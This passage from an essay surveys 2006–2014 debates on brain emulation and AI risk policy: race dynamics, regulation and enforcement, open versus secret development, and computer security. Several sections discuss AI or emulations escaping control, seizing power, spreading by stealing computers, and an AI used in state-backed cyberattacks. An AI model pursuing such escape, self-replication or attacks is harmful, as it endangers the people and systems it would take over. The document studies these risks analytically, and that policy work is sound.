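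A critic questioned whether emulation would help. He accepted that a group controlling it could spend thousands of subjective years on safe AI, while people without it had at most 150 years, and more likely 50 to 80, before somebody built unsafe AI. But emulation would speed up everyone else's research too. Safe and unsafe AI would both arrive sooner, and unsafe AI would still be easier to build. Safety researchers would benefit only if they had more emulations and hardware than all their competitors, which he thought no more likely than solving the problem beforehand.

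Dai replied that the contest for emulation would be fairer because both sides would be trying to build the same thing, so a small advantage may be enough to win. Before emulation, the safe side needs far more people and money than its rival because its task is different and much harder. He added that the winner needn't be interested in safety at first. A group that dominated emulation would already have most of what AI could give it, so it could take its time and might decide that safe AI was the best next step.

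The critic agreed that the later contest might offer better odds, but still thought them low. He argued that much would already have been lost by the time it began, and that a winner might rush into AI out of plain stupidity. He therefore recommended developing enough theory in advance to make deliberate delay respectable. He also saw the choice as a gamble on how hard it is to build unsafe and safe AI. If unsafe AI is easy to build, the world may not survive until emulation arrives, so people should try to build safe AI now. If it is hard, safe AI is hard too, and the work will have to wait for emulated researchers.

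The faster emulations run, the smaller Dai's advantage can be. Suppose unsafe AI takes U subjective years of work, safe AI takes k times as long, and both sides' emulations run s times faster than people. A leader who starts L calendar years ahead finishes safe AI before a rival finishes unsafe AI if L is larger than (k − 1)U/s. If U is 100 and k is 10, the lead must exceed about 11 months at a thousandfold speed-up, nine years at a hundredfold, and 180 years at the memo's fivefold. So at modest speeds, Dai's small advantage is enough only if the leader can use it to stop rivals from building AI.

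Emulation might also shorten the safe side's task. Armstrong, who believed it would make safe AI "tremendously easier", suggested instructing an AI to do whatever a particular emulation would advise after a thousand subjective years of thought, so that the designers would not have to write down human values themselves. He also thought that emulations could keep pace with a fast AI, making it harder for the AI to escape control. If emulation reduced k from 10 to 2, the lead required at a hundredfold speed-up would fall from nine years to one. Someone would still have to build an AI that reliably followed the instruction, and choose a person whose advice everyone else could accept.

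## Regulating research: proposals and doubts, 2007 to 2013

Salamon's plan needed a leader who was well ahead and chose to spend the extra time on safety. A government might instead try to slow everybody down by law. Several writers of the period considered this, and most doubted it would work. Nearly all were thinking of AI. The exception is Hanson and Hughes (2007), who argued about emulations in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, but they mostly discussed how a government might control emulations that already exist, not whether it could stop a rival from building the first one.

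### Could a government control copies?

The debate took place by email in March and April 2006. It began with a 1994 essay in which Hanson predicted that emulations, which both men called uploads, would multiply until their wages fell to roughly the cost of running them. Hughes had attacked the essay in a book, calling the future it described a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson protested that he had made a forecast and not a recommendation. He explained that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case and then ask what different rules would change.

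Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow the transition if emulations made the economy double every couple of weeks, because he thought change at that speed was dangerous and undemocratic. He wanted to limit how many copies anyone could make. He also suggested labour laws: nobody could work more than 50 hours a week, employers couldn't use drugs or chips to make workers loyal, and every emulation would have to spend at least 30% of its processing time on its own unpaid interests. The loyalty rule would be easy to get round, because the superorganisms Shulman described a few years later could get most of their loyalty from the choice of whom to copy, without drugs or chips.

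Hanson thought the only way to keep wages far above the cost of making another emulation was to prevent most emulations from existing. He illustrated the difficulty with an emulation named John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Suppose the hardware for each employee costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. If Smith obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers.

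Smith saves up to $990,000 a year by cheating. If inspectors catch one such business in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $9.9 million to deter him. If the legal wage were $10, he would save only $90,000, and a $900,000 fine would be enough. Hanson concluded that the further a rule moves wages from their unregulated level, the harsher the enforcement has to be, and he found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages more than tenfold.

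Labour inspectors normally get help from underpaid workers, who have a reason to complain, but Smith's copies share his aims and would keep quiet. To catch him, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have needed and investigate firms that report too few. It would also need other countries to do the same, or Smith could move his computers somewhere with no minimum wage. Hanson said this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

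Hughes replied that people also evade taxes and break existing labour laws, and nobody concludes that governments should give up on law. He expected technology to make enforcement cheaper. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeding driver would take about ten times as many traffic police, but a tracking device in each car could do it cheaply. Voters could then decide how much surveillance they would accept in return for protection from runaway AI and uploads. He admitted that democracies sometimes decide such things badly.

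His example is weaker than it looks, because a tracker only has to measure a car's speed, while an inspector has to work out what a computer is doing. Labour law can work despite a good deal of cheating, since most workers still get the legal wage if one firm in a hundred underpays. But a ban on developing a dangerous technology may fail the first time somebody evades it, so Hanson's objection is more serious for a law meant to stop a race than for the laws he and Hughes were discussing.

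Giulio Prisco, who commented on the debate, suggested that developers might adapt the software locks publishers use against piracy, so that nobody could run a stolen mind as a slave. This would protect emulations without requiring inspection of every machine. He expected hackers to find ways around the locks, and a government that wanted stolen copies for a military project could afford very good hackers.

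Hanson made another argument against delay in his 1994 essay, in a passage that Hughes quoted back at him. He wrote that computers would keep improving while politicians held up emulation, so the first people to use it would start with cheaper copies and faster minds and gain a larger advantage over everyone else. If the price of computing halves every two years, a ten-year delay means that the same money buys 32 times as many copies on the first day. Hanson was concerned about inequality between individuals, but the arithmetic applies equally to countries. A law that held back brain scanning but not computing could make the eventual winner's lead more valuable. It would not have this effect if computing power were the last requirement to mature, because computing would then determine when emulation arrived.

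He preferred to tax emulations and their copies and give the money to people who lost their livelihoods. He pointed out that, counted per head, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, since each copy would earn very little. Asked which of these groups should count as poor, Hughes first said that "rich to poor" was clear enough. He later conceded that it was a serious problem to decide whether a family of copies was one rich individual or many poor ones. Legislators would have to settle this before they could write a tax law or decide who could vote on it.

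### Why bans on AI research might fail

The other writers asked whether governments could control research before it produced a dangerous system. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), a short essay by an American law professor, was largely a reply to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had called for "relinquishment", which meant abandoning technologies that could lead to machines with general human intelligence. McGinnis didn't discuss emulation, but his essay rests on the idea that thinking can take place equally well in a brain or a computer, which emulation also requires.

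His main objection was military competition. Armed forces increasingly depended on computers, and the United States had gone from using 10 Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. If the United States stopped its research, he argued, hostile states would have more reason to continue theirs. He also thought this would leave everyone worse off, because the United States kept the peace and could be trusted with such weapons more than most countries. That claim will persuade only readers who share his view of American power. The Chinese or Russian government could accept his argument about competition and conclude that it should speed up its own research.

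Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, reached a similar conclusion without favouring any country. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is close. They expected that some countries would then ban the technology, while others would pursue it eagerly and pull ahead as diplomats were still negotiating. They thought an international ban was feasible only if progress then ran into severe technical obstacles, which would give diplomats time to catch up.

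They also warned that a ban many countries broke could be worse than none, because research would move from cooperative countries to "rogue nations", whose developers might care less about ethics. They acknowledged that the ban would also slow research somewhat. Whether it would be worse than no ban depends on what people do with the extra time and on how much more careful the law-abiding developers would have been, since they might also be careless if their country were racing.

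To enforce a ban, a government has to find the research. McGinnis thought, as Shulman and Armstrong did a year later, that AI research would be much harder to find than a nuclear weapons programme because it "can be done in a garage". Institutions no richer than colleges were doing it at the time. He doubted that a country could enforce a prohibition even on its own residents, who could make a great deal of money from their inventions. Goertzel and Pitt added that research might go underground, where nobody could see the dangers developing. Data centres and brain-scanning facilities, however, are easier to find than a garage.

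Inspectors who found the research would still have to decide whether it was dangerous. Joy had proposed that scientists and engineers take something like the Hippocratic oath, promising not to do research that could lead to machines displacing the human race. McGinnis thought many would refuse because they didn't share Joy's fears, and that governments and employers would press the rest to break the oath. Even those who wanted to keep it would struggle, because they couldn't predict which discoveries would advance AI.

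Goertzel and Pitt developed this point furthest, arguing that early steps towards general AI look much like useful, narrow-purpose software that people would not give up. They doubted that the American government would force search engines back to the standard of 1997 because newer ones processed language too well. If it banned AI in financial trading, a hedge fund programmer could quietly replace the approved statistical formula with a program that learns. They also asked at exactly what level of intelligence a regulator would ban a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of about a dozen specialists had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards general AI without reaching a definite conclusion.

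But a regulator doesn't need a perfect test. Speed limits and drinking ages are crude, but they reduce accidents. A rule that caught most dangerous projects and some harmless ones could slow a race if the harmless ones could get permission to continue. The objection is strongest against a complete ban whose enforcers must be right every time, and much weaker against a requirement to register large projects or report accidents. Neither essay discusses these milder rules much.

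Goertzel and Pitt struggled to find a historical case of an advanced economy holding back a vaguely defined technology because of speculative long-term risks, when the technology had obvious short-term benefits in many industries. Their nearest example was nuclear power, which government policy slowed. But nuclear power is confined to one industry, its economic benefits seemed relatively modest, regulators can define it clearly, and its dangers are immediate.

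### Paying for safe AI instead

Since he thought bans were futile, McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI with human-like abilities that would not decide on its own to harm people. He believed machines with such abilities were more likely to be indifferent to humans than malevolent, because evolution had not given them an urge to put themselves first. He thought programmers could correct this indifference by making the machines take human values into account.

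He thought a prize might not work, because nobody could define the finished product clearly enough to say who had won. The government also knew too little to write a list of requirements. He therefore recommended grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

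McGinnis contrasted this with the position of the Singularity Institute, which agreed that relinquishment was infeasible but, as he read it, wanted the government not to intervene. He thought public money would enable friendly AI to outpace more dangerous versions. If friendly systems kept a lead in computing power, people could also use them to find defences against dangerous ones and to assess the risks of other fast-moving fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology.

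The reviewers on his panels would face much the same difficulty as regulators, because they too would have to judge which work was safe. Their mistakes would usually do less harm, since a bad grant only wastes some money, whereas a bad ban can stop useful research altogether. But every project also had to advance AI, so a panel that was wrong about the safeguards would have funded progress towards a dangerous system.

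Competition between countries also threatens McGinnis's own proposal. If it is strong enough to make governments break a treaty, it may also make them cut corners in research they fund. McGinnis replied that the United States would have "powerful incentives" to keep its military AI from turning on people. Every country has that incentive, but in the 2013 race model, teams that fear a disaster still give up safety when a rival is close behind. His grants would help most if they produced safeguards that were quick to use, because a government in a hurry might still adopt them.

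Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. They intended their recommendations to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one, which gives a standard for comparing bans and grants. Their claims concern AI, but the same standard makes sense for emulation.

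Suppose the chance of a controlled explosion this century is 10% and the chance of an uncontrolled one is 40%. A law that slows all research equally might cut these to 5% and 20%. That would prevent some disasters, but an uncontrolled explosion would still be four times as likely as a controlled one. Grants for safety research could improve this ratio even if they delayed nothing. A delay can improve it too, provided that safety researchers keep working while everyone else waits. So a law that exempted safety research would improve the ratio more than one that stopped the whole field, if officials could tell safety research from other research.

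In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI Towards Friendliness and Wisdom*, Cox (2015) wrote that he thought mainstream ethical theories were badly suited to building and educating friendly machines, and that basic laws and company policies could encourage the development of better theories. Like McGinnis, he wanted the law to promote work rather than ban it, an approach that does not require officials to find every violator.

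### Building early and in the open

Goertzel and Pitt were building a general AI called OpenCog as an open-source project. They asked whether it would be safer to develop AI this way or in a secret installation with carefully selected staff. They preferred openness, but said this was an intuition they could not prove.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that openness makes mistakes easier to find, because more people can examine public code and outside theorists can point out flaws in a public design. They were also very sceptical of elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, and they listed ways a secret project could go wrong even if its founders had the best intentions. Someone might corrupt its leaders, an outside force might seize it, or a member might take the work to a rival after an internal quarrel. During a race, a secret project would be an obvious target for spies, so secrecy might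 hide it from the public better than from its main rival.

However, anyone could copy an open project and turn it into something dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt observed that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because their members seldom have the skills to turn published research into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how far this lack of skill would protect against misuse. It offers no protection against governments, which can hire skilled engineers and are the competitors in an arms race.

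Goertzel and Pitt's most surprising recommendation was to develop advanced AI sooner. They argued that the same ideas would produce slower progress in 2012 than ten or twenty years later, when computers and programming tools would be better, so an early start would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up. Hanson had reasoned the same way about emulation, and both arguments share a weakness. Research that starts earlier also finishes earlier unless something else slows it down, and it gives everyone, including careless developers, more to build on. Goertzel and Pitt also had an interest in the conclusion, since it justified continuing their own work.

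They briefly considered a drastic alternative, an "AGI Nanny" with at least human intelligence and great power to watch and police the world. It would forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AI or radically enhancing human brains until people understood how to do so safely, and would then give up control. They saw no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but they didn't know how the nanny could come to power ethically or whether it would behave as planned. They also thought the plan could start a race, with one team building the nanny while another hurried to build a self-improving AI, each from its own copy of the same open-source code.

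Goertzel and Pitt discussed brain emulation only in passing. They thought that if engineers could copy a human in detail and give the copy a closely human-like body, we would understand its ethical behaviour very well by comparing it with ordinary people, though it might still suffer serious psychological problems from having no normal childhood or family. They didn't expect anyone to build such a copy in the short or medium term, so they gave no advice about regulating the work.

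### What legislators did, and what they might do about emulation

Goertzel and Pitt predicted that governments were very unlikely to ban general AI, and thought that no rule could separate it from ordinary software clearly enough for government policy. Two laws now in force support their prediction about bans but weaken their claim about rules. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators avoided defining intelligence by counting computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. Neither law fits emulation well, because an emulation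 would get its abilities from a scanned brain and not from training.

A law about emulation would need a different trigger, such as scanning a whole human brain or running a model made from one. Both are easier to define than general AI. By the tests that Goertzel and Pitt drew from nuclear power, emulation would be easier to restrict than AI in some respects. A half-finished emulation has few uses outside research and medicine, and no large industry would have to give up products it already sells. But the long-term dangers of emulation are just as speculative as those of AI, and emulation would become harder to restrict once the first emulations could do paid work. A government could therefore pass a restriction more easily early on, when voters and ministers have the least reason to think about it. It would also have to decide whether the law should cover neuromorphic AI.

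## Computer security, war and openness: Eckersley and Sandberg in 2013

Laws about scanning or running brains would achieve little if people could easily steal emulations and the computers they run on. Eckersley and Sandberg made computer security central to *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. They claimed only that emulation had a "non-zero chance" of appearing within a century. They asked whether it has any predictable features that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and which policies might make it safer.

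They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the remaining problems. It also seemed to depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They were more confident about some of their conclusions than others:

| Conclusion | How confident they were |
|---|---|
| Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it | The connection seemed strong |
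| Emulation is safer if it arrives sooner, because computers will be slower | It appeared so, "broadly speaking" |
| Emulation is safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them | It may be so, but this prediction is weaker and depends more on the scenario |
| Open research makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers, and may make it more dangerous if they can't | They tentatively favoured openness, because some arguments suggest that good security is possible |

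### Stolen computers as stolen workers

A processor works in steps called cycles, and whoever controls the cycles decides what the computer does. Eckersley and Sandberg thought much depended on whether property rights in these cycles are "essentially enforceable". In practice, an owner has such a right only if she can keep other people off her machine, regardless of the law.

Criminals already steal processor time to send spam or mine cryptocurrency, but the stolen time isn't worth much to them. An emulation could use it to run another copy of itself, gaining a skilled worker who shares its aims. Eckersley compared this with ordinary wealth in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), a grant-maker's notes of an interview with him. A billionaire who leads badly will probably fail to build a successful organisation. An emulation's copies would need less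 management because they all want the same thing, so a thousand times the resources could give it a thousand times the capacity.

Emulations that steal computers could also multiply much faster than those that buy them. If each copy took a week to break into another computer and start a new copy there, one emulation would become about a million in 20 weeks. A law-abiding group would have to earn money for each new machine and wait for a factory to build it. If computers are easy to steal, power therefore goes to whoever is best at breaking into them.

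An attacker could also kill emulations by breaking into the computer that runs them. A malicious program could erase them and leave the hardware working for the attacker to use, whereas the fighting in most wars destroys some of what the winner hoped to gain.

### How mistrust could start a war

Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might want to attack first, and that their attacks might escalate in unexpected ways. An example shows why it matters whether the computers survive an attack. Suppose two groups own 1,000 computers each and care only about how many they end up with. Whichever group attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, and the loser ends up with nothing.

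If the war would destroy half of all the computers, the winner would finish with 1,000. Attacking is then worth 800 computers on average, less than the 1,000 each group has in peace. But if a group thinks there is an even chance that its rival will attack, waiting is worth only 600 (half of 1,000 plus half of the 200 it can expect after being hit first), so it does better to attack. Anything that reassures both groups could prevent this war, because it is caused by fear.

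If the winner can take its rival's computers undamaged, it finishes with 2,000. Attacking is now worth 1,600, even against a rival that is certain to stay peaceful, so reassurance doesn't help. In this case, attacking is better than staying peaceful whenever the first attacker is more likely than not to win.

Most people would hesitate to gamble everything they have on an 80% chance of doubling it. A superorganism of the kind Shulman described might hesitate less, if it had saved copies of its members where the enemy couldn't reach them.

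Eckersley and Sandberg also considered other routes to violence. If emulations run much faster than people, human leaders may have no time to think or negotiate. People might use violence against emulations that are gaining power and driving down wages. Rivals might also mistake defensive measures for preparations to attack. This mistake is especially easy in computer security, because a team that searches its own software for flaws also learns how to break into the systems of everyone else who uses it.

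In the interview with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley listed dangers that come from who the emulations are. A sociopath might gain power by being copied. Competition might favour aggressive emulations, or those that reproduce as much as they can. The latter might come to own everything without violence, so secure property rights wouldn't remove every danger.

Governments would also have to decide whether to treat an attack on emulations as killing people or as destroying data. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) suggested assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. A government that took this view would see the deletion of a million emulated citizens as a massacre, and its people might demand retaliation on the same scale. An attacking government that saw only lost data might not expect that response.

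### If the attacker always wins

One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to the online discussion *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, where a participant called it intriguing and disturbing. If attackers always won, several other proposals from this period would fail.

The earlier proposals all assume that a computer will keep doing what its owner intends. Without that security, Salamon's leading state would lose its time for safety research as soon as a rival stole its emulations. Shulman's inspectors could not rely on any program to protect them from tampering. Even if a project carefully chose and tested its volunteers, a thief could alter the copies afterwards.

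A state in this position could disconnect its emulations from outside networks. That would make them harder to attack, but they would also find it harder to trade or work with anyone else, and spies could still enter the building. The state could also threaten to answer a computer attack with bombs, since even the most skilled attackers need machines and electricity. This might deter an attacker with known data centres, but it could also start a shooting war over stolen processor time, especially if the state blamed the wrong party.

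The scenario might end with one group controlling every computer and forming a singleton, in effect a world government. That group would be whoever was best at breaking into computers, which is a poor basis for choosing a government. It might not be safe either, because if its own copies began to disagree, each faction could attack the others as easily as the original group had attacked its rivals.

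Emulations also might not be the best attackers. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* thought that if capable non-human AI arrived first, it would probably find emulations fairly easy to hack or enslave. The security of emulations would then depend on whether people had already learned to defend computers against AI.

Attackers don't always win against real computers, and defenders can improve their odds by not relying on a single system. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into each of ten systems, and the systems have nothing in common, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. But if they all run the same software, one flaw may open all of them, and the chance of losing all ten is close to 50%. Emulations might be especially vulnerable to a shared flaw, since it would be cheapest to run them all on the same program.

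### Has AI helped attackers or defenders more?

AI offers an early test of what happens when software can do the work of security experts. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $150 per task.

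This is good news for defenders, who could afford to check far more code than human experts could. But attackers could run similar systems, and the AI found more flaws than it fixed. Attackers don't need to fix flaws, though they do have to use them to break in, which the contest did not test.

Attackers have also used AI outside contests. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had also broken into government websites. These cases show that AI can carry out much of an attack, but they are weak evidence about the overall balance between attack and defence, because successful attacks make the news much more often than successful defences.

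The answer depends partly on how quickly defenders install patches. If an organisation takes a week to install a patch after its supplier announces a flaw, a human attacker has a week to exploit the flaw, while an emulation running 100 times faster than a person has nearly two subjective years. To keep up, defenders would need equally fast emulations or AI, and would have to let them change important systems without waiting for human approval. Anyone who took over those emulations or AI would then control the systems too.

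The evidence doesn't support the assumption that attackers always win, but it also doesn't show that people can enforce property rights in computing power. Defenders have the improved tools they need, but many still install patches at human speed.

### Why slower computers might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg thought it broadly safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual. Suppose the computing power for one emulation costs a million dollars when scientists first get emulation to work, and the price halves every two years. After 20 years it costs about a thousand dollars. During those years, people can pass laws and fix security problems as they watch emulations enter one occupation after another. If the neuroscience takes 20 years longer, the first working emulation costs about a thousand dollars, and society doesn't get that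 time to adjust.

The difference could be much larger. Sandberg used "overshoot" to mean the number of emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first became possible. In his 2014 model, when neuroscience or scanning was the last requirement to be met, the most typical overshoots were below a thousand, but the overshoot reached several billion or more in a quarter of cases and 10¹⁶ in a tenth. The most extreme cases combined a late breakthrough with an unexpectedly simple brain, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

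In the model, an early date also doesn't guarantee slow emulations. Arrivals limited by neuroscience or scanning were the ones with spare computers, and they tended to come earlier than those limited by computing power. An emulation's speed depends on how much computing power exists compared with what it needs. If a crude model of the brain is good enough, even an early emulation could run fast. But whatever a brain requires, finishing the other research sooner leaves less time for spare computing power to build up, so the argument for slower processors still holds.

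The demand for electricity might slow things further. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation needed far more energy than a living brain, and in some it needed more than the world's current electricity production. A state could hardly build a secret army of emulations that used so much power. Sandberg expected energy costs to matter most for early emulations whose arrival had depended on computing power.

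A race would weaken this protection, because governments can spend far more than a million dollars. If a million dollars pays for one emulation at human speed, a government with ten billion dollars can run 10,000 of them. The balance of military power might then change quickly while the wider economy still changed gradually.

Slower computers also conflict with Salamon's plan, which relied on fast emulations to give safety researchers more time. But people designing weapons or looking for flaws in a rival's computers could use the same speed. Trusting the leader to put safety first is a reason to prefer fast emulations, but anyone who expects several hostile states to get the technology at about the same time should prefer slow ones.

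Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that the long fall in the price of computing might end before neuroscientists understood enough to run an emulation. If so, further delay would add no spare computing power, and this reason for wanting emulation early would disappear. But he noted that the brain is small and uses little power, and that no computer chip yet resembles it. He took this as some evidence that engineers would find other ways to improve computers even if the existing trend ended.

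Early arrival would also leave people less time to build secure computers and institutions that could keep the peace. Slow emulations on badly protected machines might be more dangerous than fast ones on well-protected machines. The claim about timing is therefore most convincing if security would not improve much during the extra years.

### Scanning brains before understanding them

Scanning and neuroscience could also mature in either order. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be safer if scanning came first, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Laboratories could store scans of many brains while neuroscientists worked out how to turn a scan into a working model, and then run them all. If neuroscience were ready first, the first person whose brain was scanned well enough could be copied immediately, before anyone else's scan was ready. Sandberg similarly warned that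 if scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

More templates should make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. Suppose one volunteer in a hundred has a dangerous trait that testers miss. With a single template, there is a 1% chance that every emulation has the trait. With 100 templates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has it, but probably only about one emulation in a hundred will be dangerous. If defenders are strong, the other 99 can contain it. If attackers always win, one dangerous emulation may seize everything, and more templates make a disaster more likely.

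Different templates don't ensure a balance of power. A government that scanned 100 loyal officers would have a varied group of emulations that all worked for the same side. It would help more if several countries and independent organisations had their own scans when the method began to work.

Scanning first also has a disadvantage. If neuroscience then comes last, it can bring the sudden arrival that the argument for slower processors was meant to avoid:

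| Last requirement to mature | Warning | Emulations at the start | Variety of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Probably long, as researchers emulate larger and larger animals | Few or slow, except for very rich projects | Can be large if laboratories have stored scans |
| Neuroscience | Possibly very little | Possibly many and fast | Can be large for the same reason |
| Scanning | Some, if others can see the scanners improving | Possibly many and fast | Probably small at first |

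The best order for both aims is scanning, then neuroscience, then computing power. Scientists can influence this order only a little, because many other industries pay for better computers. They could do more to decide whether scanning or neuroscience gets money first, but Eckersley and Sandberg were least confident about that choice.

### When openness helps

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended developing emulation with open scientific methods and free or open-source software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. If computers can be kept secure, openness lets many groups reach emulation at about the same time, and none can simply take what the others have. A small lead then matters less, and each group has less reason to fear its rivals.

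If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, the same openness gives more people a working emulator and more reason to steal the machines and scans to use with it. Secrecy would limit how many people could do this, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because a state good enough at breaking into computers could steal the secret program too.

A laboratory could publish the software that runs emulations and keep its brain scans private, just as a bank can use a public encryption method with a secret key. But if a scan leaked, the public software would make it immediately useful. Without that software, a thief would still have to develop the neuroscience needed to run the scan.

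Publishing methods may also reveal how far each project has got. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a close race more dangerous, a risk separate from computer security. A project could publish most of its methods but little about its latest results, though outsiders would then be less able to check its work.

The security condition is hard to meet. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification, which shows that people can write some software to an extremely high standard. But an emulator would be much larger, and a proof about the software doesn't rule out tampered chips or a dishonest operator.

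In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley said it was technically feasible to design computers that were "encrypted all the way down". In practice nobody did, because such systems are less convenient to use. Companies often encrypted data while sending it but left it readable while a server processed it. He thought strong encryption was easier for a simple service such as text messaging than for email or maps. Encryption that ends when a program starts would do little to protect an emulation, because its data is being processed the whole time it runs.

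A race makes this worse, because if security slows a project down, a government afraid of losing may leave it out, and openness is then no longer safe. The case for openness is stronger if projects have to show that their computers are secure before they publish a complete emulator. They could still publish earlier research on scanning and neuroscience, though that might also help rivals who weren't following the rule.

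Experience with open-source software supports both sides. In April 2014, the month the paper appeared, engineers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that protected a large share of the web's encrypted traffic. Anyone could have read the code, but the flaw had been in released versions for two years. In 2024 an engineer found a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program used by many other systems. Someone had spent more than two years winning the trust of its maintainer to put it there. An intelligence agency could try the same with an open emulator. The engineer who found the XZ back door noticed partly by luck that logins were half a second slow, and the public code then helped him work out what had happened.

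Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, is more optimistic than Eckersley and Sandberg. It expects the early stages to be open source and sees no threat of large-scale violence from emulation. It argues that an emulation bent on destruction would stand out by using so much electricity and buying so much hardware, unless it operated from one of the few very large data centres, which people monitor constantly. But an attacker who steals processor time uses machines that other people have already bought and powered, so the argument depends on computers being secure, which Eckersley and Sandberg thought was uncertain.

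Eckersley was also cautious about extending the case for openness to AI. He told Open Philanthropy that private development at large companies might concentrate power in a few hands and that greater openness might reduce this risk. He added that one would have to weigh this against any downsides.

### Open research and secret state projects

A government that prefers secrecy can ignore a recommendation to work in the open. It could read everything other laboratories published, add its own improvements and publish nothing. Open research might then help the secret project more than its open rivals.

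Software licences would not prevent this. The best-known free software licence, the GNU General Public License, requires people who distribute a modified program to share its source code, but people who only run it privately don't have to. A military emulation project would have little reason to distribute its software, and a court would struggle to enforce even a stricter licence against a project it didn't know about.

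Openness could still reduce the damage. If public research is nearly as good as secret research, the secret project's lead is short. The rest of the world would also understand the technology well enough to recognise what such a project could do and to prepare defences. This requires open laboratories to have enough money and computing power to keep up, which free software alone doesn't provide.

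The people who supervise a secret project may also fail to restrain it. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that a secret American court approved most of the National Security Agency's surveillance requests, often with few details of the programmes. He also thought the United States protected whistleblowers poorly, especially those with security clearances. He was talking about surveillance, but judges might also see little of a secret emulation project's work, and its staff could risk prosecution if they reported a danger.

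Public pressure can work when outsiders can see what organisations do. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had published scorecards showing which email providers encrypted messages sent between their servers. In the year after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance, the share that did so rose from about a third to two thirds. Engineers at three or four of the 20 largest providers thanked the foundation for helping them persuade their companies. The leaks must also have contributed to the rise. A similar scorecard could compare the security of public emulation laboratories, but not secret ones.

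Governments might instead agree on technical controls. Eckersley discussed shutdown codes for military drones that would require several people to use their keys together, so that no single person could misuse the codes. Rival states could in principle divide the keys to an emulation facility in the same way. But Eckersley noted that a drone's operator could block the shutdown by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antenna in aluminium foil, and that keys can be stolen. A state that holds the emulation hardware could similarly remove the control or build a second facility without one, and the other states would need inspectors to find out.

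## Who paid for brain mapping, and what was kept secret, since 2008

Eckersley and Sandberg could recommend open research, but they couldn't stop a government from running a secret project. Military and intelligence agencies have paid for a good deal of brain research since Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Little of it is emulation research in the strict sense, but it has produced brain-like chips, maps of neural wiring and better ways to record neural activity, all of which could help a later emulation project.

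### Chips for unmanned vehicles

DARPA began funding its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to develop chips that process information somewhat as neurons do. In an unclassified budget document, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), the agency predicted that the technology would "revolutionize warfare" by letting robots on land, under water and in the air operate without remote control. DARPA spent $23.7 million on the programme in the 2011 fiscal year, budgeted $29.6 million for 2012 and requested $24.0 million for 2013.

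Those sums cover the whole programme, in which IBM led the best-known project. eWeek's *IBM Unveils SyNAPSE Chip That Mimics the Human Brain* put DARPA's funding for that project at about $53 million by 2014. The Next Platform, a trade publication, later gave a figure of $150 million. The budget entry doesn't list IBM's share separately, so it can't be used to check either figure.

In August 2014 IBM unveiled the chip, called TrueNorth, and published the design in *Science*. TrueNorth has a million electronic neurons, as DARPA had wanted, but only 256 million connections between them. DARPA's 2012 plan had called for a hardware system with about ten billion. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) stressed how little power the chip used and suggested putting it in mobile robots and remote sensors. It also suggested that neuroscientists could use arrays of such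 chips to test models of neural networks.

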